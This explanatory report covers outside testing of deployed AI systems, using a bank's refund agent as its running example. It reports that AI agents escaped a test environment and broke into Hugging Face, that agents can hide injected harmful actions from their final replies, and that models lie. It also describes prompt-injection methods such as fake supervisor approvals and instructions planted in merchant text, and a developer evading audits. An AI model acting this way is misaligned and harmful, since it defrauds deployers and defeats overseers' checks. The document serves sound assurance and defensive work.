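# Buyer-Commissioned Independent Testing of Deployed AI Systems

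## What is a buyer-commissioned test of a deployed AI system?

In a buyer-commissioned test of a deployed AI system, an organization has an outside tester examine an AI service that the organization uses or is about to use. The tester measures the service, attacks it, or does both. The tester works on the service as the organization runs it, with its own instructions, data, tools and users.

Frontier providers, the companies that develop the most capable AI models and sell access to them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, arrange most outside testing of AI. They invite or pay experts to examine a model, often before its release. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that this leaves the providers largely in control of what is assessed, who runs the tests, who pays and what is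 published. Organizations that adopt these models need tests in their own setting, but they rarely have the information from the developer that such tests can require.

Suppose a bank buys an AI customer-service agent to handle complaints. It buys the agent from an integrator, a company that builds finished products on other companies' models. The agent reads each customer's message, looks up the account and writes a reply. It can also issue refunds of up to $50 without anyone's approval. The bank is the buyer, which laws often call the deployer, and the integrator is its vendor. If the bank had bought directly from OpenAI, its vendor would be a frontier provider.

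### The model, the product and the deployed system

People will say that this bank "uses" a certain model, which runs together three things that a tester could examine.

The model is the trained network that the frontier provider rents out. It takes in text and produces text, and it holds no customer accounts or refund policy. The integrator turns the model into a product by adding standing instructions, a component that fetches documents, filters on inputs and outputs, and a connector to a payment system, and may sell the same product to a dozen banks. The deployed system is the model together with the instructions, data sources, tools, filters, permissions and human checks of one particular use. Here, that includes the bank's refund policy, customer records, $50 limit, and the staff who review anything larger.

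A wrong refund can start at any of these levels. The model may follow an instruction in a customer's message that it should have ignored, the integrator's connector may accept whatever amount the model writes, or the bank may have loaded last year's policy. *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, from the research group TAIRC, argues that a purchaser should assess the model as part of a particular system, doing a defined job under enforceable contract terms. A reseller may add moderation, an integrator may add retrieval or ranking, and the purchaser brings its own documents and access rules, so the model named in a proposal may behave quite differently from the service that staff use.

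Kalkar and colleagues reach a similar position by considering what a tester may conclude. They argue that a finding should apply only to a defined service, never to a developer or a model family in general. The tester should record the version and its components, the permitted uses, the users, the data and outside tools, the controls, and whatever the test left out. For the bank's agent, this record would include the model version, the integrator's release, the refund limit and the kinds of customer the agent serves. A good result at this bank would not apply to an insurer that bought the same product.

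Several companies control these pieces. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a contract clause that the US General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, proposed in June 2026. The draft clause distinguishes the developer that trains the model, the operator that hosts and runs it, the integrator that configures it for a use, and the service provider that delivers the finished application. One company can fill more than one role. In the bank's case, the frontier provider controls the model's training and built-in refusals, and decides when to retire a version. A cloud host controls the servers that run the model. The integrator is also the service provider, and it controls the standing instructions, the filters and the payment connector. The bank controls its data, its limits and its staff.

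The bank contracts with the integrator, which contracts for model access with either the cloud host or the frontier provider. The cloud host has its own agreement with the frontier provider. The bank therefore has no contract with the company that trained the model. It can hold that company to a duty only indirectly, if each seller in the chain has passed the duty on to its own supplier, which lawyers call flow-down. (The draft federal clause had a separate flow-down clause for each of its four roles.) Other banks have their own cloud accounts and contract with the host directly, which shortens the chain by one link.

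### Evaluation, red-teaming, penetration test and audit

An evaluation is a planned measurement of how a system performs or fails on defined tasks. For the bank, it measures how often, in a thousand ordinary messages, the agent refunds money that the policy says to keep or keeps money that the bank owes. The result is only reliable to the extent that the test messages resemble real ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), uses a customer-facing application as an example and recommends that the prompts, style of interaction and task difficulty approximate real use. The guidance covers tests that software can grade and treats red-teaming as a separate activity outside its scope.

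Red-teaming is authorized testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail, as an adversary would. The bank would use it to find out whether a determined customer can get money out of the agent. One method is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the system reads so that the system obeys the attacker. For example, a complaint about a late card might include a line saying that a supervisor has already approved a refund. Testing the agent on a thousand honest messages would reveal very little about this risk, because the agent could handle 999 of them correctly and still pay out every time somebody used wording that tricks it.

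The term "red-teaming" is used loosely. A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), described it as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. The flaws listed in the order included discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behavior and misuse. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of such exercises. If a vendor promises the bank only "red-teaming", the bank therefore knows very little about what testing will be done.

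In a penetration test, a practice from computer security, testers with permission try to break into networks, servers and accounts, and report how far they got. At the bank, they might test whether an outsider could reach the customer database or steal the credentials that the agent uses to issue refunds. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that a penetration test of an AI system is incomplete if it looks only at infrastructure and ignores the ways an attacker can influence the system's behavior. The bank's servers could be secure while the agent issues refunds to anyone who asks. Under the paper's standard for red-teamers, a scenario counts as a penetration-test finding once the tester has shown a feasible route for the attacker and tied the resulting behavior to an operational objective that it violates. An unauthorized refund would meet that standard,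 but a rude reply probably would not.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, defines an audit as obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfills requirements set beforehand. The bank might ask whether the integrator keeps the logs it promised, and whether refunds above $50 go to a member of staff. An auditor can often answer both questions from records, without messaging the agent.

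The meaning of "audit" also varies. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) reserve "audit" for a check on a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and use "assurance" for work that also examines how people built and run the system. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "audit" for a much larger review of a frontier developer's safety and security claims and practices, with deep access to non-public information. They exclude companies that only deploy or integrate other companies' models, and say that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if the underlying frontier model or system had also been audited.

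How much that condition matters to the bank depends on the result. If the tester gets the system to grant a forbidden refund, the fault is real regardless of what anyone knows about the model's training. A clean result is weaker evidence, because the tester has seen only how the system responds to the chosen attacks, and knowledge of the model might have suggested others.

A commissioned test, as in the bank example, is an evaluation of the deployed system, a red-teaming exercise on it, or both. It can also use penetration-testing methods where the agent interacts with other software.

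### Independent of whom?

Vendors like to describe their products as "third-party tested". The phrase has a settled meaning in international standards and several unsettled ones in AI.

ISO/IEC classify testing by the tester's interest in the thing being tested. First-party testing is done by the organization that provides it, and second-party testing by someone with a user's interest in it, such as a purchaser. Third-party testing is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A consultant who acts for the provider and under its control is still doing first-party testing, and one who acts for the purchaser on the same terms is doing second-party testing. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) use the same scheme and list an organization's audit of its external provider as second-party.

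AI researchers have borrowed the words and moved the lines. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, describe a spectrum from in-house (first-party) through contracted (second-party) to independent (third-party) evaluation. For Kim and colleagues a third party is anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Applied to the bank's agent, the three schemes give these labels:

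| Who tests the agent | ISO/IEC | Longpre and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The integrator's own developers | First-party | First-party | Not third-party |
| A firm that the integrator hires and directs | First-party | Second-party | Third-party |
| A firm that the bank hires and directs | Second-party | Second-party | Third-party |
| A researcher with no stake in either company | Third-party | Third-party | Third-party |

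A firm that works for the integrator can thus be a first, second or third party, depending on which definition is used. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body for frontier providers, describes "third-party assessments" as confirming evaluations or safety claims and complementing the developer's internal risk assessment. Such an assessment would be first-party under the ISO/IEC standard if the developer controls the assessor.

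The label also depends on what is being tested. If the bank hires a firm to examine the agent as a check on the integrator's product, that is second-party testing, since the bank is a purchaser. But the bank also provides the agent to its own customers. If it later shows them the same findings as proof that its service is safe, the findings seem to count as first-party evidence under the ISO/IEC definitions.

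It is more useful to ask who pays, who chooses the tester, who sets the scope and who owns the results.

Whoever pays for a test also tends to choose the tester. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for the ratings of their own securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top grade. An AI company that shops around for its evaluator puts the same pressure on evaluators to be lenient.

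A narrow scope can undermine a test even when nobody pressures the tester about the findings. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who red-team generative AI, one participant described receiving a list of keywords and holding discussions only within that list, with no broader goal. A tester working under those terms could report honestly on every keyword without ever trying the refund function. Whoever owns the results also controls who sees them, so if they belong to the integrator, the bank may get only a summary, or nothing.

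*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from control of the computing power, money and model access needed to run it. For a 2025 international exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and prepared test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published record shows no instance of Kenya running the models itself. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects, in which evaluators who designed their tests without controlling the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. The bank's tester works in a very different setting but can face the same problem, since it may write every attack and still depend on an account that the integrator, the cloud host or the frontier provider can close.

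Judged by these questions, a commissioned test is largely independent of the vendor but much less so of the buyer. The bank pays, picks the firm, sets the scope and receives the findings, so the integrator has little opportunity to soften them. But the bank may have announced a launch date, or may prefer that nobody look closely at the refund policy its staff wrote, and a tester who hopes for more work from the bank has an incentive to accommodate it. This matters less for the bank's private decision about whether to switch the agent on, because the bank bears much of the harm if it fools itself. A regulator or customer who reads the same findings has more reason to ask what the bank left out. TAIRC notes that even an independent tester can pick unrepresentative cases or the wrong measure, so independence doesn't guarantee a good test.

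### The right to commission a test

The bank needs permission to test the system because other companies own much of what its testers would attack. The strongest form of permission is a testing right, a contract term that entitles the buyer to run or commission tests and obliges the vendor to permit them. An audit right entitles the buyer to inspect records, controls or compliance, but does not necessarily allow anyone to test the system.

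Three claims about testing rights call for different kinds of evidence. The first, that buyers should have these rights, is a judgment about costs, risks and who ought to bear them. The second, that frontier providers rarely grant them, can be checked by reading contracts and published terms, and a person can accept it while doubting that buyers ought to have the rights. The third is that access to vendors' red-team results could partly substitute for an outside test. These results come from adversarial tests that vendors run themselves or choose outsiders to run. Frontier providers publish some of the findings in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and report its tests, limits and safeguards.

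## Why can a well-tested model still fail in a particular deployment?

The case for testing the deployed system depends on the claim that the bank's agent may behave differently from the model inside it. Frontier providers test their models at length before release, so the bank could reasonably ask why those results aren't enough. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, cannot capture how people use a system, what attackers send it, or how the model and its data drift. Recent experiments show which changes matter, and some matter less than one might expect.

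### Instructions

The integrator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every customer message. A language model generates its answer from all the text it receives, so the same complaint can get a different reply when the system prompt changes.

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) measured how much the system prompt can change a model's results. Each of 11 models judged 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, under each of ten system prompts. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, let through under 1% of the phishing emails when the prompt described a security-first assistant and 97% when it described an efficient one.

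Careful instructions can create a weakness of their own. Litvak's best prompts told the model to check whether the sender's domain matched the links in the email. With them, models caught up to 93.7% of phishing and wrongly blocked 3.8% of legitimate mail. But when attackers used one domain for both sender and links, the same kind of prompt lost up to half its detection rate. The models had followed the rule correctly, and the attacker had satisfied it. The bank would make a similar mistake if it told its agent to pay whenever a message quotes a genuine transaction number, since a dishonest customer has plenty of those. (Sender and links matched in 98.4% of Litvak's legitimate emails, which flattered the rule. Real inboxes are messier.)

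Measurements inside models suggest one reason safety instructions are unreliable. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) compared 17 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Instructions about persona and format changed the models' internal processing deeply, while instructions about safety barely did. If the bank's model works the same way, an instruction to use a warm, efficient tone could affect the agent more than the instruction not to give refunds outside the policy.

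Much of what a system prompt changes is simply how ready the model is to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated this readiness from the ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. They used signal detection theory, a method that psychologists apply to yes-or-no judgments. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then:

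d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination. A lower c means that the model refuses more of everything.

Suppose the bank's agent turns down 90% of dishonest refund claims and 10% of honest ones. Its d′ is 2.56 and its c is 0. The bank adds a stern line about fraud, and the agent now turns down 97% of dishonest claims and 25% of honest ones. Its d′ is still 2.56, but its c has dropped to −0.60, so the agent has become stricter without getting any better at telling dishonest claims from honest ones. If the bank counts only the fraud it stops, it will see the rise from 90% to 97% but miss the rise in honest claims turned down.

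Gupta and Tanwisuth found roughly this pattern across 13 models, eight kinds of system prompt and three levels of clarity. More explicit instructions lowered the average c from 0.506 to 0.363 but did not significantly change d′. The evidence is stronger for the ten open models, because the three frontier models answered only 28 to 30 requests each.

### Training, documents and filters

An integrator may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the job. This adjusts the same weights that produce the model's refusals, and *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that it can weaken those refusals even when the examples contain nothing harmful. The bank's examples might be old complaints that staff had mostly settled in the customer's favor. A model trained on them would pick up the staff's tone, and perhaps also their habit of giving customers what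 they ask for.

General safety tests may miss the damage. Seth and colleagues call any single safety benchmark an unreliable summary of a model's safety, so their software averages refusal rates over seven benchmarks. They warn that even this average is incomplete, partly because it doesn't distinguish appropriate refusals from indiscriminate ones. A fine-tuned model could keep a high average refusal rate on general harmful requests and still have become more likely to pay refunds that the bank's policy forbids.

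Fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) looked at models that developers had fine-tuned for medicine. Safety improved consistently in one family, UltraMedical, and got worse in three others. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, also found surprising variation in safety measurements after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. A good result for the integrator's spring version is therefore weak evidence about the safety of its autumn version.

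Most service agents also use software that searches the bank's files for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with documents that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic that did not contain the answer, and with random harmless documents. Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct harmful answer 6.4% of the time with no documents and 41.3% of the time when a document contained it. Qwen-2.5-7B's rate rose from 15.9% to 82.9%.

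Some of the bare models' apparent caution was probably a lack of information. The bank's agent may seem discreet about how the bank detects refund fraud only because it doesn't have that information. If somebody loads the staff fraud manual into the document store, the agent may explain the checks to anyone who asks.

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) reported that harmless documents also make models less safe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without retrieval and 7.9% of the time when the retrieved documents were safe. The newer experiment supports this only for some models. When given documents that were on the same topic but lacked the answer, three of the five models gave harmful answers at about their baseline rate or below it. The rate rose slightly for Phi-4 and more clearly for Qwen-2.5.

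Filters are separate programs that screen incoming messages and outgoing replies. Their makers build them around general harms such as violence and hate speech, which have little to do with tasks such as handling refunds. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) tested four filters on 10,400 inputs and 7,340 outputs from red-teaming of real financial question-answering systems. In their default settings, the filters caught 7% to 22% of the unsafe inputs and 1% to 12% of the unsafe outputs. After the researchers rewrote the filters' instructions to cover financial risks, one filter, ShieldGemma, caught 35% of the unsafe inputs but also flagged about a third of 649 ordinary business questions.

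The filters did badly even on the general harms they were built for. Llama Guard 3's F1 score, which reflects both missed violations and false alarms, was 0.94 on its own test set but 0.34 for those harms in the financial material.

Layers of defense slow attackers down. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98% of them beat the introductory task, and about 34% beat the final one, which had multi-step defenses. Some players presumably gave up before the end, so the gap overstates the defenses' effect, but it is still large enough that the bank should want to know when its integrator drops or replaces a filter. If the provider ran its tests with filters that the bank's agent lacks, the results may overstate how well the agent resists attacks.

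### Tools and permissions

A model that only writes text can embarrass the bank. Once the integrator connects it to the payment system, the same mistake moves money.

Tools also bring in text from people other than the customer. When the agent looks up an account, it reads transaction descriptions that merchants wrote, and a merchant could put an instruction in one of them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public contest, held in March and April 2025, in which nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models. They made about 1.8 million attempts across 44 simulated deployments, and more than 62,000 made an agent break its own policy. Direct attacks through the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect ones 27.1%. Where the goal was a forbidden action, such as an improper payment, the rates were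 4.2% and 36.8%. A provider that tested its model only through the chat window would have measured only the lower rates.

A later contest set a harder task and had lower success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Attackers generally had to trigger a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Newer models have since replaced most of those in both contests. But in both contests, a model's capability was at most weakly linked to its resistance to attack, so the bank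 can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

The same model can lose much more money to a successful attack in one deployment than in another, depending on its permissions. If the payment connector rejects anything above $50, a tricked agent can lose at most $50 per payment. If the limit is only an instruction in the system prompt, an attacker who also gets the model to ignore that instruction could take much more.

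A model's safety can also depend on the scaffold, the code an integrator writes to divide work among several calls to the model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a task into sub-questions and combines the results. It lowered the overall share of safe answers from 75.9% to 68.6%. On a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points but Llama 4 gained 18.8.

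Part of that drop comes from how it was measured. Splitting the task removed the multiple-choice options from most of the calls, and Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions could by itself move scores by about 5 to 20 points. But an agent can lose context in real use too. If one call summarizes the complaint and another decides on the refund, the second may receive "supervisor approved the refund" with no sign that the customer wrote it.

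### Users and reviewers

A test in English doesn't measure how a model performs with the bank's customers who complain in Spanish or switch languages halfway through. *RAG-Safety-Bench* used only English questions. Customers also differ in what they ask for and how often they try to cheat, so a setting that suits one bank's customers may not suit another's.

Hospitals encountered this problem with a model much older than today's AI agents. In 2018, Epic Systems, a supplier of medical-records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers grade such models by AUROC, the chance that a patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who does not, with 0.5 equal to guessing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports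 that outside validations of the first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that this version used fixed coefficients. The second version, from 2022, trains on local data.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the second version through 227,091 hospital encounters. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The four health systems in the study measured 0.82 to 0.92, so the vendor's figures held up well. The new version also beat the old one at every site, where the old one scored 0.65 to 0.84. The score at which a hospital should sound an alert did not carry over:

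| Second version of Epic's model | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

An alert threshold of 35 caught 60% of cases at MetroHealth, but Michigan had to lower the threshold to 14 to catch the same share. The model could distinguish cases from non-cases at both hospitals, partly because it had been trained locally at each, but a threshold that suited one did not suit the other. The bank faces the same problem if its agent pays automatically whenever a confidence score passes a threshold that the integrator chose for another client.

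Staff are another source of variation because they decide what to do with the system's output. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of a hiring service run by Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. The agency's analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and draw up shortlists for employers. The audit traced about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings, dating from September 2017 to September 2022, through seven stages.

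The overall figures looked fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The breakdown by stage and type of job revealed five disparities:

- For mid-salary jobs, 7.43% of women reached the shortlist, against 9.45% of men.
- For full-time jobs, the figures were 9.00% and 11.87%.
- Among candidates aged 46 to 55, they were 10.4% and 13.3%.
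- In 15 of 20 sectors, the vacancies matched to women paid less than those matched to men.
- Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the records, although this group is 15.6% of the city's labor force. (The data may have lost them before the audit began.)

A test of the platform alone would have missed any effect the analysts had when they chose the search terms and picked the shortlists, and they kept no record of their reasons. But the auditor could not test the platform alone, because neither the auditor nor the agency could see its matching logic. The audit therefore shows that an overall check can miss disparities within the process, but it doesn't show whether the software, the analysts or the pool of candidates caused them.

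At the bank, staff review refunds above $50, but they may well read the agent's summary instead of the whole exchange. The successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected usually left nothing suspicious in the agent's final reply. A reviewer who relied on such a reply could approve the payment in good faith.

### Updates that nobody announces

The bank's system can change even if the bank does nothing. The provider may change the model without renaming it, or the integrator may edit the system prompt for all its clients at once.

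In Litvak's experiment, the same instruction, which permitted overriding the usual check, raised the rate of wrongly blocked email by 2.6 percentage points in one model and by 65 in another. An instruction that the bank had tuned on the old model could therefore work badly on the new one.

Testers can also easily be wrong about which model is answering. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers because Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them in a test meant for Gemini 3 Pro. He accessed another model under the name "mistral-large-latest", which by design points to whatever version is current. If the bank's test report identifies the model only by a name of that kind, nobody can tell later whether the results still apply.

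A system's results can shift without any update. In Barcelona, the gap between the shortlisting rates of men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, and the audit found no record of retraining or deliberate intervention. Shortlisting rates for everyone roughly halved over the same years, so the smaller gap may reflect tougher competition more than fairer treatment. None of these studies followed one deployed agent through a provider's update, so the size of the risk from updates can only be inferred.

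### What carries over from the model

A bank can still learn a good deal from a provider's tests, because the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones seems to depend mostly on the model. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's data, the choice of model accounted for 91% of the variation in d′, a measure of this ability, that other factors left unexplained, and the kind of system prompt accounted for 8%. The 91% figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the frontier models answered a different and much smaller set of requests. Even so, a bank that wants an agent with better judgment should probably look for a better model before it rewrites the prompt.

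This is compatible with Litvak's results. A model told to be efficient may block very little, whether malicious or legitimate, which would be a change in its criterion for blocking. The failure on matched domains was different because the prompt had steered the models toward a signal that the attacker controlled, and they became worse at telling malicious cases from legitimate ones.

Ordinary scaffolds can also have little overall effect on safety. Two of the three that Gringras tried kept the whole question in view. One let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and the other had a second copy of the model criticize its draft. Each lowered the overall share of safe answers by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as practically equivalent. The effect varied by model, with the critic lowering GPT-5.2's share by 3.9 points and raising Llama 4's by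 3.8. Gringras did not include retrieval or real payment tools in the main comparison, so it provides little evidence about the riskiest parts of the bank's agent.

Models' safety rankings stay fairly stable when the models are given retrieved documents. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's experiment, Phi-4 was the safest of the five models both with and without documents, and Llama-3.1 came second. Qwen-2.5 was the exception, falling from third safest without documents to least safe when the documents contained the answer. A bank that chose its model by the provider's scores would usually choose well, but it couldn't tell in advance whether its model was an exception.

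Weaknesses also carry over between models and scenarios. In the 2025 contest, attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on the others, and models from the same provider shared vulnerabilities. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and across several model families. But they also collected 95 attacks that succeeded on Alibaba's Qwen and failed on every closed model. If somebody publishes an attack on the bank's model, the bank should assume that it works on the agent until a tester has tried it. A report that nobody broke the model is much weaker evidence about the agent, because those testers didn't have the refund tool to attack.

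## How is an outside test of a deployed system carried out?

The bank's tester has to attack the agent while its refund tool is connected. A 2025 pilot in Singapore provides a useful public record of how testers do such work. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), matched 17 organizations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how the participants chose risks, wrote test cases and graded the answers. The pilot's rules required an outside tester and a test of the application itself, even if the underlying model was also tested.

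### Harms, attackers and a fixed version

The bank and its tester first write down what would count as a failure. The agent might pay a refund the policy forbids, refuse one the bank owes, reveal another customer's data, or promise something the bank won't honor. Someone then has to rank these failures, because a few weeks of testing won't cover them all. Some teams in Singapore started from a long catalogue of AI risks and cut it down, which suits a firm that must justify its choices to a regulator. Others, including the operator of Changi Airport, started from what would hurt the deployer and its users most. This was often faster, but those teams might have to defend their choices later.

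Failures need exact definitions. AI Verify Foundation gives the example of "faithfulness", a common score for answers drawn from documents. It can mean that the documents support the answer, or only that they don't contradict it. If the refund policy doesn't mention timing and the agent promises the money by Friday, the answer passes only under the second definition. Some facts also matter more than others. A summary of a colonoscopy report is useless if it gets the number of polyps wrong. At the bank, the amount and the recipient matter in the same way.

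The tester describes each attacker by what that person controls. A dishonest customer controls only the messages they send, a merchant controls the transaction descriptions that the agent reads, and an employee may be able to edit the policy documents. Insiders are easy to forget, but a test can include them. In Singapore, for example, the testing firm Vulcan tried to get confidential designs and hidden instructions out of a manufacturer's employee-only assistant.

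Next, the bank and the integrator freeze the system. They agree on a dated model version, the integrator's release, the standing instructions, the filters, the document store and the payment limits, and promise not to change them until the test is over. The frontier provider may not cooperate, so sending the agent the same few messages every morning can help the tester notice an unannounced update. The agent's answers vary from run to run even without an update, so a small change could still go unnoticed.

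### What each level of access adds

The tester could use the same chat window as any customer. More access makes the test faster or more revealing, but different kinds of access require agreement from different companies. The provider's terms may restrict testing at every level of access.

| What the tester gets | What it adds at the bank | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Attacks that any customer could try, at typing speed | Bank and integrator |
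| Programming interface (API) | Thousands of attempts that the tester can repeat | Integrator |
| Instructions, filters and permissions | Attacks aimed at the rules the agent follows | Integrator and bank |
| Logs of each step | The part that failed, and payments that the agent tried to make but another control blocked | Integrator |
| Model internals | Possible signs of deception or tampering | Frontier provider |

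Logs were valuable at Changi General Hospital, where an application summarized medical reports and recommended follow-up care. The tester, Softserve, first compared the final output with a doctor's answer. It then added two checks that ordinary code could do: whether the model had extracted the right facts, and whether those facts led to the right recommendation under the published medical guideline. At the bank, the tester could likewise check whether the agent read the amount correctly, and then whether the policy allows a refund on those facts. If only the second check fails, the integrator knows to look at how the agent applied the policy.

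Many testers don't get this far. Four of the Singapore teams had trouble tracing what happened inside the application. Five faced confidentiality, privacy or security limits that affected access to test data, system prompts and even the application itself.

Whether the bank should push for access to the model's internal activity, the last row of the table, depends on what it wants to know. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks. They varied how much of the audited model's internal activity the probe could see, how many queries it had, and the probe's size. They did not vary access to prompts, tools or logs, so their results apply only to the last row.

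The first task was to estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The difference is between average outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone. The bank's main question, how often the agent pays wrongly, is also about outputs, so its tester would probably learn more from another thousand attempts than from the model's internals.

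In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some of the auditor's queries with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the final prediction did no better than chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Internal access raised its AUROC, the measure used in the sepsis studies, by nearly 0.2 on average. The bank faces a similar risk because an integrator could connect the tester to a more cautious copy of the agent than customers get, and the answers alone might not reveal the switch. A cheaper remedy than internal access is for the bank to send some of the same messages through ordinary customer accounts and compare the results.

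The third task was to detect lies by four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. A probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without internal access reached an AUROC of 0.90. Access to one internal layer raised this to 0.98, and a probe with that layer reached 0.92 with only 100 transcripts. Further layers added almost nothing on average. Probes with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but averaged 0.67 on new kinds. A bank with internal access could still miss the kind of deception it cared about if its probes had not been trained on that kind.

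Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can sometimes trade one resource for another. For example, a bank that can't see inside the model might ask for a higher query limit instead. The study's exact figures for these trades won't apply to the bank's case, since two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs.

Time and scope also limit a tester. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, with six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions. The researchers could not query the main model involved.

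### The test environment and the cases

The tester needs a copy of the bank's service that cannot affect real customers or move real money. The copy contains invented customers with plausible histories and a dummy payment system that accepts and records the same requests as the real one without transferring any money. The dummy system should enforce the $50 limit at the same point and in the same way as the real one, because with looser or stricter controls the tester would be testing a different agent.

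Testing a copy of the system can mislead in less obvious ways. AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025) reports that high-volume testing triggered the system's protection against floods of traffic. A tester who mistook blocked messages for refusals by the agent would overestimate its safety.

Good test cases are hard to find. Thirteen of the 17 Singapore teams named test data as a problem, far more than named any other. The bank can take ordinary cases from past complaints, with names removed, in roughly the mix of languages and subjects that customers send. Rarer cases require some invention. One tester took 100 normal queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant and altered them to include missing values, wrong numbers and faulty logic. At Changi Airport, testers and business staff made up several kinds of traveler, and software then generated large numbers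 of questions for each. For the refund agent, someone might write complaints that have no date, give the wrong currency, or concern a payment the bank has already returned.

Adversarial cases need local knowledge too. Fourtitude, an integrator, sells a customer-service chatbot to public agencies and utilities in Malaysia. It worried that the chatbot's answers might offend religious or racial sensitivities there, which its tester, AIDX, was poorly placed to judge. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) reports that Fourtitude supplied example prompts and AIDX built its attacks from them. The bank's fraud staff could likewise give the tester tricks that customers have already tried on human agents.

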